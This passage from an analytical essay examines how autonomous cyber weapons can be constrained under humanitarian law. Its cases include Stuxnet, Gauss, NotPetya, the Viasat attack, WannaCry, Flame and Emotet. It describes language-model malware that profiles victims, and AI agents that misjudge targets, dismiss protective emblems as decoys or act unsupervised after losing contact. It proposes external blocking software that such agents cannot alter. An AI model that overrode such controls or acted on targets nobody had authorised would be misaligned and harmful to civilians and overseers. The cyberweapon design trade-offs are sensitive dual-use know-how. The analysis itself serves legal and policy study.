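Few attackers could write such a profile. Langner concludes that the creators must have tested the payloads on working centrifuges containing real uranium gas, and that they had detailed knowledge of the plant's valves and sensors. That knowledge could go out of date. When Iran changed the number of centrifuges in each group, the older payload would no longer have worked. Missing the target is safer than matching the wrong machine, because a missed target harms no civilians. Attackers who knew less about the plant would have needed a broader profile, which would have missed fewer targets but matched more of the wrong machines.

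### Payloads that unlock only on a matching machine

Most tools use an ordinary test in the code to check the machine against the profile, and run the payload if it passes. A stronger method is to encrypt the payload and have the tool calculate the key from features of the machine it is on. If the machine doesn't match the profile, the key is wrong and the payload remains unreadable.

Gauss, an espionage program that researchers analysed in 2012, used this method. According to *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, part of the program travelled on USB sticks and derived a key from the names of folders on each computer, including those of installed programs. Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of combinations without finding the key. They learned only that one folder name began with an unusual character, possibly a letter from an alphabet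 such as Arabic or Hebrew. In December 2012, Kaspersky's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* announced that a password-recovery specialist had released free software to help with the search. Nobody appears to have published a solution since.

This kind of lock restricts a payload more reliably than an ordinary test does, because a programming error cannot easily run code the tool cannot decrypt. The lock can still open on a second computer that has the same folder names. It also restricts only the encrypted part of the tool. For example, the USB component of Gauss collected information about every computer it ran on, whether or not the payload unlocked.

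Gauss's makers may have cared more about secrecy than restraint. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) presents the lock on the payload as an attempt to avoid a repeat of Stuxnet, whose workings researchers had discussed publicly. A Kaspersky researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* thought that outsiders might never learn which configuration the attackers were looking for. The attackers' lawyers could examine the payload before it was encrypted, but owners of infected computers cannot tell whether it would damage a missile factory, a bank or their own machines.

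A lock can also use an identifier that belongs to only one machine. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* describes GrayFish, which derived its key from a unique number attached to the Windows folder on the victim's computer. To encrypt the payload, the attackers must first obtain that number, normally from the computer itself. This gives them a chance to find out what the computer is for, though nothing requires them to.

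DeepLocker, which IBM researchers demonstrated in 2018, used a neural network as part of the lock. They hid ransomware in a video-conferencing program and set it to unlock when the webcam captured a particular person's face. The network could also have used a voice or a location. Unlike a check for an exact identifier, a recognition system has to accept a range of similar images, so it brings back the base-rate problem. If it wrongly accepted one face in a thousand and a million people used the program, about 1,000 would unlock the payload by mistake. A correct match could also damage the wrong machine. If the target were an officer who joined a call from a hospital computer, the payload would unlock there, because the lock checks the person's face and not the machine.

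### Lists of permitted and forbidden systems

The most direct restriction is a list of machines. A permitted list names the only machines a tool may act on, while a forbidden list names those it must not act on. Boulanin and colleagues suggest forbidden lists for physical weapons, to mark schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be, provided somebody has mapped the surroundings first.

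A tool with a permitted list cannot act on a machine that nobody has listed, but a tool with a forbidden list can. Imagine a network of 5,000 machines in which operators have identified 40 targets and 200 machines that belong to a hospital. With a permitted list, the tool can act on 40 machines at most. With a forbidden list, it can act on 4,800, including every machine the operators know nothing about, though a profile may reduce that number.

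A permitted list is the closest equivalent to a surveyed area, because users can examine every machine on it before they release the tool. But it is of little use when the tool is meant to find targets that nobody has located. It also goes out of date, so users have to check what the machines now do as well as whether the identifiers are correct.

AI agents can assess each machine instead of relying on a fixed profile. Criminals already use language models in a similar way. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, then uses language models to profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (Decipher, 2026) describes ClosedQuorum, an implant that uses several language models to choose its next action, although nobody has confirmed its use in an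 attack.

A military agent could make such an assessment before it used a payload, and might spare a clinic's server that happened to match a fixed profile. It could also misjudge a machine in ways nobody had predicted. Designers could reduce this risk by combining the agent with a list of permitted machines. Separate software that the agent could not alter would block any action on an unlisted machine. The agent could only rule out machines on the list, so its mistakes would make the user miss some targets but could not add new ones.

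The separation matters because an agent that misreads its surroundings, as some did in the 2026 incidents, may also misread a list it has to interpret itself. Even separate software needs a reliable way to recognise the listed machines, because defenders can copy a listed machine's name or address onto a decoy.

### The digital emblem

A forbidden list would be more complete if the owners of protected machines could mark them. The ICRC has been working on such a mark for medical and humanitarian organisations since 2020. In armed conflict, a red cross, red crescent or red crystal marks a building so that combatants know IHL protects it. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, a digital emblem would identify protected organisations' servers and other digital assets in the same way.

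After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose a technical design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). Swissinfo describes the emblem as a digital signature, which is data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. It would cover the ICRC, the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, and both military and civilian health services. Digital Watch's *Promoting the Digital Emblem* adds that each state would decide which organisations to endorse, and that each emblem would carry several states' endorsements. An army could not invent an emblem for its headquarters on its own, although a dishonest government might still endorse one.

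The emblem is not yet in general use. An international conference of states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement encouraged the work by consensus in 2024, and the project's second phase began in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). IT Brief New Zealand reports that this phase should involve two technical standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the International Telecommunication Union. The phase also requires guidance for protected organisations and talks with those who would have to recognise the emblem.

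States have not yet settled the emblem's legal basis. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* lists several options, including an amendment to existing protocols, a new treaty, declarations by individual states and special agreements between the parties to a conflict. IHL already protects hospitals whether or not they display an emblem, so these options concern recognition of the emblem, not the protection itself.

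Standards bodies also have to decide what an emblem marks. *DIEM*, from heise online, reports that Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union asked at an early meeting on the subject whether an emblem on a secure connection would protect the domain, the data or the computer. If a clinic keeps its records on a rented server shared with fifty other customers, and the emblem covers only the clinic's data, a tool that shuts down whole machines cannot determine from the emblem whether it may shut down the server.

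An autonomous tool will respect the emblem only if its programmers make it check for one before every action. In a network with no outside connection, the tool must also carry the information it needs to verify signatures. The check must not expose the intruder, or operators who want to stay hidden will be tempted to leave it out. If these conditions hold, software may apply the rule more consistently than a tired operator would, because it runs the same check on every machine, however many there are.

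The programmers must also decide how the tool should treat a machine without an emblem. A small hospital may never have installed one, and water utilities, schools and banks would not qualify for one. A tool that treated every unmarked machine as a possible target could attack any of them. A missing emblem can therefore never justify an attack, although the tool can use an emblem to rule out a particular machine.

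For an AI agent, the check for the emblem belongs in the separate software that blocks forbidden actions. An agent that reads the emblem itself may understand its meaning and still dismiss it as a decoy or part of a simulation. If the software blocks the action whenever it finds a valid signature, the agent has no chance to make that mistake.

Attackers who do not intend to respect the emblem could also use software to find it automatically and compile a list of victims. Swissinfo quotes Stéphane Duguin, head of a Geneva foundation formerly called the CyberPeace Institute, as saying that humanitarian organisations are easy targets for extortionists and states. Attackers who do respect the emblem can still cause harm by disabling an unmarked machine on which a marked hospital depends, such as one that controls its electricity supply.

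## Limiting spread and knock-on effects in shared networks

A target profile limits which machines a tool may damage, but not how many it enters on the way or how much harm comes to people who depend on a machine that matches. With physical weapons, commanders can load fewer munitions and keep civilians away, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that forces already use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out. Users of a cyber tool can cap the number of copies it makes, although a reliable cap is hard to design. They have much less influence over the tool's surroundings because the network belongs to someone else.

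### How copying multiplies

Suppose a self-propagating tool starts on one machine and each copy makes three more. The first generation has 3 copies, the second 9 and the third 27, so after three generations the tool is on 40 machines, including the first. After ten generations it is on 88,573. The total after *g* generations is (3^(*g*+1) − 1)/2. About two-thirds of these machines belong to the latest generation, so a user who stops the tool one generation late is responsible for roughly three times as many machines.

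The formula assumes that every attempt succeeds and reaches a new machine. In a real network many attempts fail, and the spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes on average. If the average is below one, the spread dies out. A tool that makes three attempts per copy and succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.9 new copies, and it can be expected to reach about ten machines in all. At a 40% success rate the average is 1.2, and in a large enough network the expected total passes 1,400 by the thirtieth generation. If the machines in a test network are slightly better protected than the real ones, the spread could easily die out in testing but keep growing in the real network.

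Chance makes such tests harder to interpret. Even at the 40% rate, about 56% of outbreaks that start from a single machine die out by themselves because the first few copies happen to fail. A tester who runs the tool once and sees it stop therefore learns very little about whether it will stop next time.

### Caps on generations, copies and totals

Designers can cap the spread in several ways:

| Cap | What a copy has to track | Effect | Weakness |
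|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | Its distance from the first copy | Every line of copies ends at a fixed depth | One copy on a central server could reach thousands of machines in a single generation |
| Copies made by each copy | How many it has made | Slows the growth | The lines never end, so there is no ceiling |
| Both together | Both numbers | A firm ceiling, such as 40 machines for three copies and three generations | The ceiling rises steeply if designers increase either number |
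| Total number of copies | Every other copy | Limits the total directly | Copies need a shared count that they can all reach |

Stuxnet had a version of the second cap, three computers per USB stick, and still infected about 100,000 machines.

A single copy cannot work out the total number of copies. It can carry a record of the copies it descends from and count those it has made, but its machine holds no information about how many other lines exist or whether they are still growing. Copies could report to a central counter, but this requires a command channel, and if the count is delayed, several copies can act on the same out-of-date number. Copies in an isolated network may be unable to reach the counter at all.

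Designers could limit spread without keeping a count by giving the first copy an allowance of, say, 40 machines and having each copy divide what remains among its successors. The total could then never exceed 40, even if the copies could not communicate. However, some of the allowance would go to parts of the network that contain no targets. The ceiling would also fail if an administrator cloned an infected virtual machine or restored it from a backup, since this would duplicate the copy along with its allowance.

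Limits can also fail because their designer weakened them. The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a machine already had a copy, but about one time in seven it stayed even if the machine did, so that administrators could not keep it out by falsely signaling that a copy was already there. Copies piled up on the same machines and overloaded them. The worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

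AI agents may be easier to cap in number if the underlying model runs on the operators' own servers. An agent on a distant machine cannot act without those servers, so the operators can limit how many agents they serve at once. The operators lose this control if each copy carries its own model.

A ceiling on the number of machines makes legal assessment possible, but the user must still carry it out. If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC also holds, the user must judge every possible strike in advance. If an analyst needed ten minutes per machine, 40 machines would take less than a working day, while 88,573 would take about seven working years. A cap of 40 does not determine which machines the tool will reach, so to examine them beforehand, the user also needs a list of permitted machines or a network small enough to map completely.

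### Harm beyond the target machine

The number of machines is only a rough guide to the harm, which can occur at several removes from the target:

- **The target machine** may lose its data or stop working. Technicians can often reverse this by restoring a backup.
- **Dependent services** stop because the machine has stopped. A foreign ministry's mail server may also carry the health ministry's mail.
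- **Third parties** have no part in the target's work, but suffer because they share a resource with it or because the tool spreads to them.

According to a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones, whereas the reverse is usually true of physical attacks. In October 2016, for example, attackers overwhelmed Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, with a flood of traffic. They targeted one company, but many people lost access to Twitter, Spotify and the *New York Times*, which relied on Dyn to direct visitors to their sites.

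Choosing a milder effect does not always reduce this harm. Programmers usually prepare a system for the loss of a connection, so a hospital pharmacy may switch to paper when its supplier's server goes offline. If the server stays up but sends wrong stock figures, the pharmacy may keep relying on them. An attacker who corrupts data to avoid destroying anything could do more damage than one who turns the server off.

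The law takes account of at least some of these effects. The Tallinn Manual includes expected indirect harm to civilians in the proportionality assessment. Margulies adds that even when a state acts in lawful self-defence, unintended spillover into a third state's networks would be an unlawful use of force. He presents this as part of an emerging duty, and minor disruption would hardly amount to force.

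### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya began to spread from Ukraine. It encrypted computers and demanded a ransom of $300, but its makers had not kept track of the keys needed to unlock them. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), Britain and the United States attributed it to the Russian military in February 2018. American prosecutors later charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, though no court has tried them.

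According to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), the attackers launched NotPetya through a backdoor they had planted in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used for tax reporting. Few people elsewhere had any use for M.E.Doc, which roughly limited the first infections to companies operating in Ukraine. NotPetya then copied itself through connected networks without human help, partly using a leaked American exploit. Multinational companies had Ukrainian subsidiaries that used M.E.Doc and shared networks with offices abroad, so the choice of M.E.Doc did not keep those copies within Ukraine.

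The Cipher Brief argues that the Kremlin expected the code to affect only Ukrainian businesses and government agencies, but some security researchers suspect that the Kremlin was content to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. In either case, nothing in the code would have confined it to the country.

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and news reports for the losses of large listed firms outside Ukraine and Russia:

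| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | $670 million | Could not fill some orders, including for vaccines |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Its subsidiary TNT Express still had delays six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Its logistics chain broke down |
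| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Production and shipping stopped at several sites |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | Hospitals lost its dictation and transcription services |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Sites lost email for days |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Damage stayed limited because its systems were not fully integrated |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, the companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much. Customers with few alternative suppliers bore most of this loss. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, or on the suppliers of the companies hit. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting knock-on effects, since most of the measurable harm occurred one step away. However, the study measured company finances and left out hospitals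 and government agencies.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, NotPetya infected Heritage Valley, which runs two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites in Pennsylvania. The group lost patient histories and laboratory records, and had no access to critical surgery, cardiology and radiology systems for about a week. Heritage Valley later sued Nuance, alleging that the infection had arrived through a trusted connection between the two. An attacker who studied Ukrainian tax software would have had little chance of finding that connection.

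Estimates of the total damage are much less certain than those of individual losses. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) and Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* both give the usual figure of $10 billion. Its best-known source is a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former presidential adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg. No calculation was published with it. Although the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Fortune, 2018), Verisk, which supplies data to insurers, lists three earlier outbreaks as more expensive, including Mydoom in 2004 at $38 billion.

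The figure for Ukraine is no more certain. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces the common estimate of $560 million to a remark by the Ukrainian finance minister, whose "boldest assumption" was a loss of 0.5% of GDP. If this figure and the global total are both right, about 94% of the damage fell outside the country the attackers targeted. Axios, however, cites the security company ESET as placing 80% of the damage in Ukraine. The two claims may be compatible if ESET counted infected computers rather than financial losses, because a stoppage at Merck costs far more than one at a small firm in Kyiv.

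Johansmeyer concludes that fears of runaway code may be exaggerated, since even the highest loss estimate was a manageable share of Ukraine's economy. That comparison shows how well an economy absorbs a loss, but it is a poor test of control. A better test is the share of the harm that fell on people the attackers had no reason to hit.

### The attack on Viasat

Harm can spread just as widely from a tool that does not copy itself. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian forces invaded Ukraine, attackers disrupted KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They got into the part of the network that managed customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. The satellite was unharmed. In May the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

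Ukraine's armed forces shared Viasat's service with households and businesses across Europe. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere lost their connections. In Germany, the operators of about 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor or control them remotely, although the turbines kept generating power. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

A cap on the number of copies would have made no difference, because the attackers reached every modem from a central point. The scale of the attack depended on how many customers the service had. This should have made the harm easier to foresee than NotPetya's, since attackers with access to the management network could at least have learned that many of the modems were outside Ukraine, though it would have been harder to learn that some of those modems served wind farms.

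The military advantage that could justify such harm is also unclear. A senior Ukrainian official first spoke of a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but later explained that the armed forces had relied mainly on other links. The attackers may have expected a greater advantage than they gained, and proportionality is judged by the expected advantage.

### Separating military from civilian systems

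Attackers have few ways to clear civilians out of a network. They can choose an isolated target or act at night, when fewer people use a service, but they cannot move other customers off a shared server. A public warning would give defenders time to remove the implant. Cutting the target's outside connections before releasing a tool might stop it from spreading, but would also cut off anyone who needed those connections.

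Defenders can do more to limit these effects, and in an armed conflict Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires them to take precautions. As far as feasible, each party must try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take any other precautions needed against the dangers of military operations. For networks, this could mean running military systems on separate equipment, keeping them off the internet, and not renting space for them on servers that also hold medical records.

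Separation between systems can limit the damage from an attack even when nobody designed it with war in mind. WPP lost far less than other companies because its systems were only partly connected. The attack on Viasat affected one section of KA-SAT that mainly served consumers, while customers of the satellite's separately managed government and mobile services stayed online.

Full separation is rarely feasible, however. Armed forces buy bandwidth, software and satellite capacity from companies that also serve civilian customers, and duplicating all of it would be slow and expensive. Protecting data from one kind of attack may also require sharing more infrastructure. In 2022 Ukraine moved government data to commercial data centres abroad, which protected it from missiles but placed it in facilities used by many other customers. A separate network also does not always stop a tool from getting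 in or out, as the spread of Stuxnet showed.

Article 58 also covers only what a party controls. Ukraine had no authority over German wind turbines or Danish shipping terminals, and their owners had no reason to think they were near a military objective. A purely military network is also easier for an attacker to identify as a target, so some defenders may prefer to keep sharing networks with civilians. Even then, the attacker must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

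### The case for precise cyber weapons

In 2017 Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, American specialists in computer security and cyber policy, argued that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. For a weapon to discriminate, they said, its users must be able to direct it at explicitly designated targets, and it must minimize significant harm to everything else.

Their evidence is mainly four operations that, in their view, caused no significant damage beyond the intended targets: the floods of traffic against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, Stuxnet, and North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014. The reasons differed. The floods were aimed at particular sites and had no means of spreading. At Sony, people spent months exploring the network and decided which systems to enter. Stuxnet relied on a detailed target profile to limit damage.

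These cases support the claim that precision is possible, but they provide less evidence about autonomy. In three of them, people or fixed instructions had specified the targets in advance. Only Stuxnet had to recognise its target without an operator, and it also infected tens of thousands of unrelated computers. Bellovin, Landau and Lin do not count these infections as significant damage.

A precise cyberattack usually takes far more intelligence than a physical attack. Attackers need enough information to identify the target uniquely, ideally down to the serial numbers of its components. They must also find out what else depends on the target, which may take a separate break-in, for example to learn whether it is a virtual machine that shares hardware with a civilian business. The weapon itself may have to collect more information, much as a camera in a guided bomb could look for children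 as well as for the target. It must also spread without disrupting other machines, which the Morris worm failed to do.

Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, objected that the draft's definition put tools for stealing data in the same category as tools for causing damage. He also pointed out that internet addresses change hands and can serve several people at once. His third objection was that some targets are only probabilities. If a tool is aimed at everyone who visits a certain website, the rule for targeting is clear, but the tool's users do not know beforehand how many people that will be, or who and where they are. This is the most serious objection for an autonomous tool, since such a target is hardly "explicitly designated" in the sense the first condition requires.

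However, Aitel did not think cyber tools are crude. He wrote that complex automated conditions are central to a modern toolkit, if only because attackers want to stay hidden. This supports the claim about precision but casts doubt on the motive for it. An attacker who is careful in order to stay hidden has less reason to be careful once secrecy no longer matters. NotPetya's makers could not have expected a program that disabled thousands of computers in a day to go unnoticed.

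The second condition is harder to meet than the first. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that the effects of cyber weapons, including secondary and tertiary ones, may be difficult to predict with confidence, though War on the Rocks published the view that concerns about unintended consequences may be exaggerated and the effects temporary. Even temporary effects can be serious, for example if a hospital loses its surgical systems for a week.

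Bellovin, Landau and Lin suggest that operators could watch for harm to neighbouring systems during an attack. They concede that nobody can monitor a connection they do not know about. Anyone trying to trace NotPetya's path from a Ukrainian tax program to a hospital in Pennsylvania would have faced this problem. Monitoring also prevents further harm only if the operators can still stop the tool.

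## Expiry dates, self-deletion and remote abort

A loitering munition can stay in the air only until its fuel runs out. Mines have no such inherent time limit, so states had to impose one. A 1996 protocol to the CCW requires at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to work after 120 days. Software also has no inherent time limit, because it runs on its host's electricity and can stay active for as long as the computer is on.

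Lists of the elements of control, including that of Boulanin and colleagues, usually separate limits on duration from the ability to intervene. For software, the same four devices serve both purposes. They differ most in what happens when operators can no longer reach the tool:

| Device | What it needs | If operators lose contact |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date, after which the tool stops working or spreading | A correct clock and an unaltered copy | The tool carries on until the date |
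| Self-deletion after the task | A reliable sign that the task is finished | The tool carries on until it finds that sign |
| Remote abort, an instruction to stop | A working command channel | The tool carries on indefinitely |
| Lapsing permission, which operators must keep renewing | A command channel and a way to measure time | The tool stops when the current term ends |

### Expiry dates

An expiry date works without communication, so users can set one even for a network with no outside connection. The tool compares the date with the clock of the computer it is on, but that clock may be wrong. A computer whose backup battery has failed may restart with a date years in the past, and the tool could then keep running for years after it should have expired. Clocks in isolated networks are especially likely to drift because the computers cannot synchronise with an outside time server. Users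 also have the fewest other ways to stop a tool in those networks. If the clock runs ahead, the operation ends early, and defenders who learn the expiry date can cause this by setting their clocks forward.

Designers can instead set a tool to expire a certain time after installation, but the countdown can restart. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom in May 2017, stopped looking for new machines after 24 hours, according to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017). It resumed whenever the computer restarted. Similarly, if each copy of a self-propagating tool starts its own countdown, new copies can keep the outbreak going for years, even if each lasts only 30 days. A fixed expiry date avoids this because it is the same for every copy.

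Users have to choose a fixed expiry date before they know how the conflict will go. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire in the second week, a tool that expires in the tenth may carry on attacking for eight weeks. The date also limits only the functions that check it. Stuxnet's expiry date, for example, stopped new infections but not sabotage on controllers the worm had already reached.

A time limit restrains fast software less than it restrains a physical weapon. NotPetya disabled thousands of computers within a day, so an expiry date one week after its release would have spared few of them.

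### Self-deletion after the task

A tool that deletes itself cannot act later, and it leaves less for others to find and reuse. Its designers have to define in advance what counts as finishing. If the task is to disable a particular server that its owners have already replaced, the tool may wait for a condition that never occurs, so an expiry date is a sensible backup.

Deletion also destroys evidence. To find out whether an attack harmed civilians, investigators need to know which machines the tool entered, what it changed there and when. Commanders need the same information to decide whether a second attack would be lawful. The self-deletion planned for the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents could leave both groups with very little of this information.

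The tool could send a log to its operators before deleting itself, but this requires a command channel. It could also leave an encrypted log on the machine for investigators to open with the operators' key. That would preserve the evidence, but it would reveal the intrusion to the victim, which most attackers want to avoid.

Deleting the program does not reverse what it has done. If it created a hidden account or switched off a security setting, that change remains unless the designers included steps to undo it.

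### Remote abort and the removal of Flame

Operators can abort a tool remotely only if it checks a command channel. Each check can expose the tool, so a stealthy implant checks rarely. An implant that checks once a week may receive the order to stop up to a week late.

Operators can still reach some isolated machines. Duqu, an espionage program discovered in 2011, could pass messages between infected computers, which let its operators contact machines with no direct internet connection. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere write in *W32.Duqu* that this also hid suspicious outside traffic. A technician who cleans one computer in such a chain may unknowingly cut off every infected machine behind it.

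The best-documented case of operators aborting their own tool is the removal of Flame, another espionage program. Security researchers exposed it on 28 May 2012. Its control servers, which had run for years, went offline within hours, according to Kaspersky's *The Roof Is on Fire* (2012). Kaspersky then took over some of Flame's domains with the help of two internet companies.

A few days later, Flame's operators sent out a removal program from servers they still controlled. IT World Canada reports that Flame already had a built-in removal function called SUICIDE, and that researchers did not know why the operators chose a separate program. The operators had finished the latest version of that program on 9 May, almost three weeks before Flame was exposed. The program reached only the infected computers that contacted the remaining servers.

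Flame's operators sent it a command to delete a long list of files and then overwrite the disk with random characters, according to The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012). Symantec caught the command on decoy computers. On an ordinary machine, Flame would have disappeared without the owner noticing. Sending the command was risky because investigators might have been watching the servers. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told the Los Angeles Times that the operators "threw caution to the wind" (*Attackers try to wipe Flame virus from infected computers*, 2012).

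Even so, the removal was incomplete. Kaspersky later found a smaller espionage tool, miniFlame, that could work with Flame or by itself. The removal program left it in place. Between 28 May and 30 September 2012, miniFlame connected to servers under Kaspersky's control nearly 14,000 times, from almost 90 internet addresses. Kaspersky estimated that Flame had infected 5,000 to 6,000 computers and miniFlame only 50 to 60.

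Flame's operators had written a removal program in advance, and they still had a command channel to at least some of the machines. Most military users could not count on conditions this good after defenders discovered a tool. The operators were also trying to hide what they had stolen, so this is weak evidence that a state would go to the same trouble to protect civilians.

### Permission that lapses unless renewed

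Operators can authorise a tool for a fixed term so that they do not rely on an abort order to stop it. The tool stops when the term ends unless they renew the permission, so if they lose contact with it, the operation ends instead of continuing.

Duqu ran for 30 days by default and then removed itself, but its operators could send components that extended the term. Symantec's *W32.Duqu*, an earlier account, put the term at 36 days. If the operators lost their control servers, the infections would eventually remove themselves. Chien and colleagues saw this as a way to avoid discovery.

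Duqu's operators could have considered each renewal individually, since Kaspersky estimates there were only 50 to 60 infections. With 100,000 infections, they would have had to automate the renewals. When a server renews every permission automatically, it confirms only that the connection works, and nobody decides whether the operation should continue.

The length of the permission determines how much a tool can do after it loses contact. If a tool takes ten actions a second and loses its connection just after a one-hour permission is renewed, it can take 36,000 actions that nobody can stop. Some may be harmless, such as reading a file name, but at that speed the tool could also shut down a great many machines.

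A shorter permission reduces this number but makes it more likely that an ordinary interruption will end the mission. Suppose an operation suffers five separate interruptions that last 30 minutes on average, and that the time an interruption has already lasted does not affect how much longer it will last. The chance that one interruption outlasts a permission of *T* minutes is then e^(−*T*/30). The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − (1 − e^(−*T*/30))^5. If the tool renews its permission constantly while it has contact, so that it enters each interruption with a full term, the results are:

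| Length of permission | Most actions after losing contact | Chance that an interruption stops the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 99.8% |
| 30 minutes | 18,000 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 52% |
| 2 hours | 72,000 | 9% |
| 4 hours | 144,000 | 0.2% |

Extending the permission from one hour to two doubles the number of possible unsupervised actions, but cuts the chance of failure from about half to less than a tenth. A commander who cared mainly about finishing the mission would choose four hours.

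A longer permission looks worse if the defenders are causing the interruptions. If they have found the tool and cut its connection, contact may never return and the mission may already have failed. The extra time then mainly lets the tool act for longer without supervision. Defenders can also exploit a short permission, because they can stop the tool by blocking its connection for a few minutes, without finding every infected machine.

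Designers can reduce the trade-off by giving different actions different permissions. A tool might be allowed to map a network for a day but need a new permission for each machine it shuts down. Designers can also limit the number of actions instead of the time, so that the limit is the same however fast the tool works. Or the tool can pause when its permission ends and resume if contact returns. This makes a short permission less disruptive to the mission, but leaves the implant in place for somebody else to find.

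### How an outsider stopped WannaCry

WannaCry spread through British hospitals and many other organisations on 12 May 2017. On each new machine, it first tried to contact an internet domain that nobody had registered. It stopped if it got an answer. Otherwise, it encrypted the machine's files and looked for other machines to infect.

The security researcher MalwareTech registered the domain that afternoon, not yet knowing that this would stop the worm. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) explains that he did this routinely to track infections and had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year.

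That evening, an employee who had examined the code told MalwareTech that registering the domain had triggered the encryption, but another researcher had concluded the opposite. MalwareTech settled the question by running the worm in a test environment. It did nothing when it could reach the domain and encrypted his files when he blocked access. Until then, he could not be sure whether he had ended the attack or made it worse. Anyone who sends an apparent stop signal to an unfamiliar tool also risks making an attack worse.

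WannaCry's makers may not have intended the domain as an abort. MalwareTech thinks it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test environments answer requests for any domain, even one that does not exist, so an answer would suggest that researchers were studying the worm.

Kryptos Logic, the company where MalwareTech worked, estimated that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before he registered the domain. Over the next two weeks or so, the company counted about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims, and estimated that the domain had prevented damage in 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The worm still entered these machines, but it stopped before encrypting anything. Machines it had already encrypted stayed encrypted.

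The protection lasted only while the worm could reach the domain. Firewall operators and internet providers who blocked the address as suspicious may have put their own users at greater risk. Attackers also flooded the domain's servers with traffic, and if they had taken the servers offline, the worm would have resumed its damage. If the worm had instead needed a permission that expired unless the servers renewed it, a server failure would have stopped it.

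Someone therefore had to keep the domain online long after the outbreak. By December 2017, Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million thwarted attacks. About 18 months after the outbreak, the domain still received more than 17 million contacts from over 630,000 addresses in one week, according to TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*. By then, Kryptos Logic had moved the domain to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from floods of traffic.

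Other people soon altered the worm. Suiche (2017) described one variant with no domain check and another with a new domain, which he registered himself. The variant without the check could spread but not encrypt, apparently because whoever changed it made a mistake. On 15 May the security company Check Point registered yet another domain, which received about one connection a second, according to Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017). By 2019 Sophos knew of more than 12,000 variants, nearly all too badly broken to encrypt anything, and it blocked 4.3 million attempts to spread them in August of that year.

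An expiry date would be just as easy to remove. A state that releases a tool can build limits into its own copies, but not into copies that other people edit.

### Police removal of Emotet and PlugX

Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. Police forces from several countries took over its servers in January 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected since April 2020, including more than 45,000 in the United States.

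Police outside the United States replaced the Emotet malware on servers in their own jurisdiction with a file they had written. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update. It cut them off from the criminals, but it did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

The file also had a removal date, which an early report gave as 25 March 2021. Hasherezade and Segura (2021) explain that the correct date was 25 April, because the code counted months from zero. They suggest that the three-month delay gave administrators time to examine their computers and look for other infections. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that German police meanwhile directed more than 50,000 systems to police servers to collect evidence. The police left the disarmed Emotet in place while people examined it, unlike Flame's operators, who had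 deleted their tool to destroy evidence.

A police program was due to remove Emotet from about one million computers on a set date, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. The program deleted the settings that started Emotet, but tried and failed to move the malware file itself. The failure did little harm because the file no longer ran.

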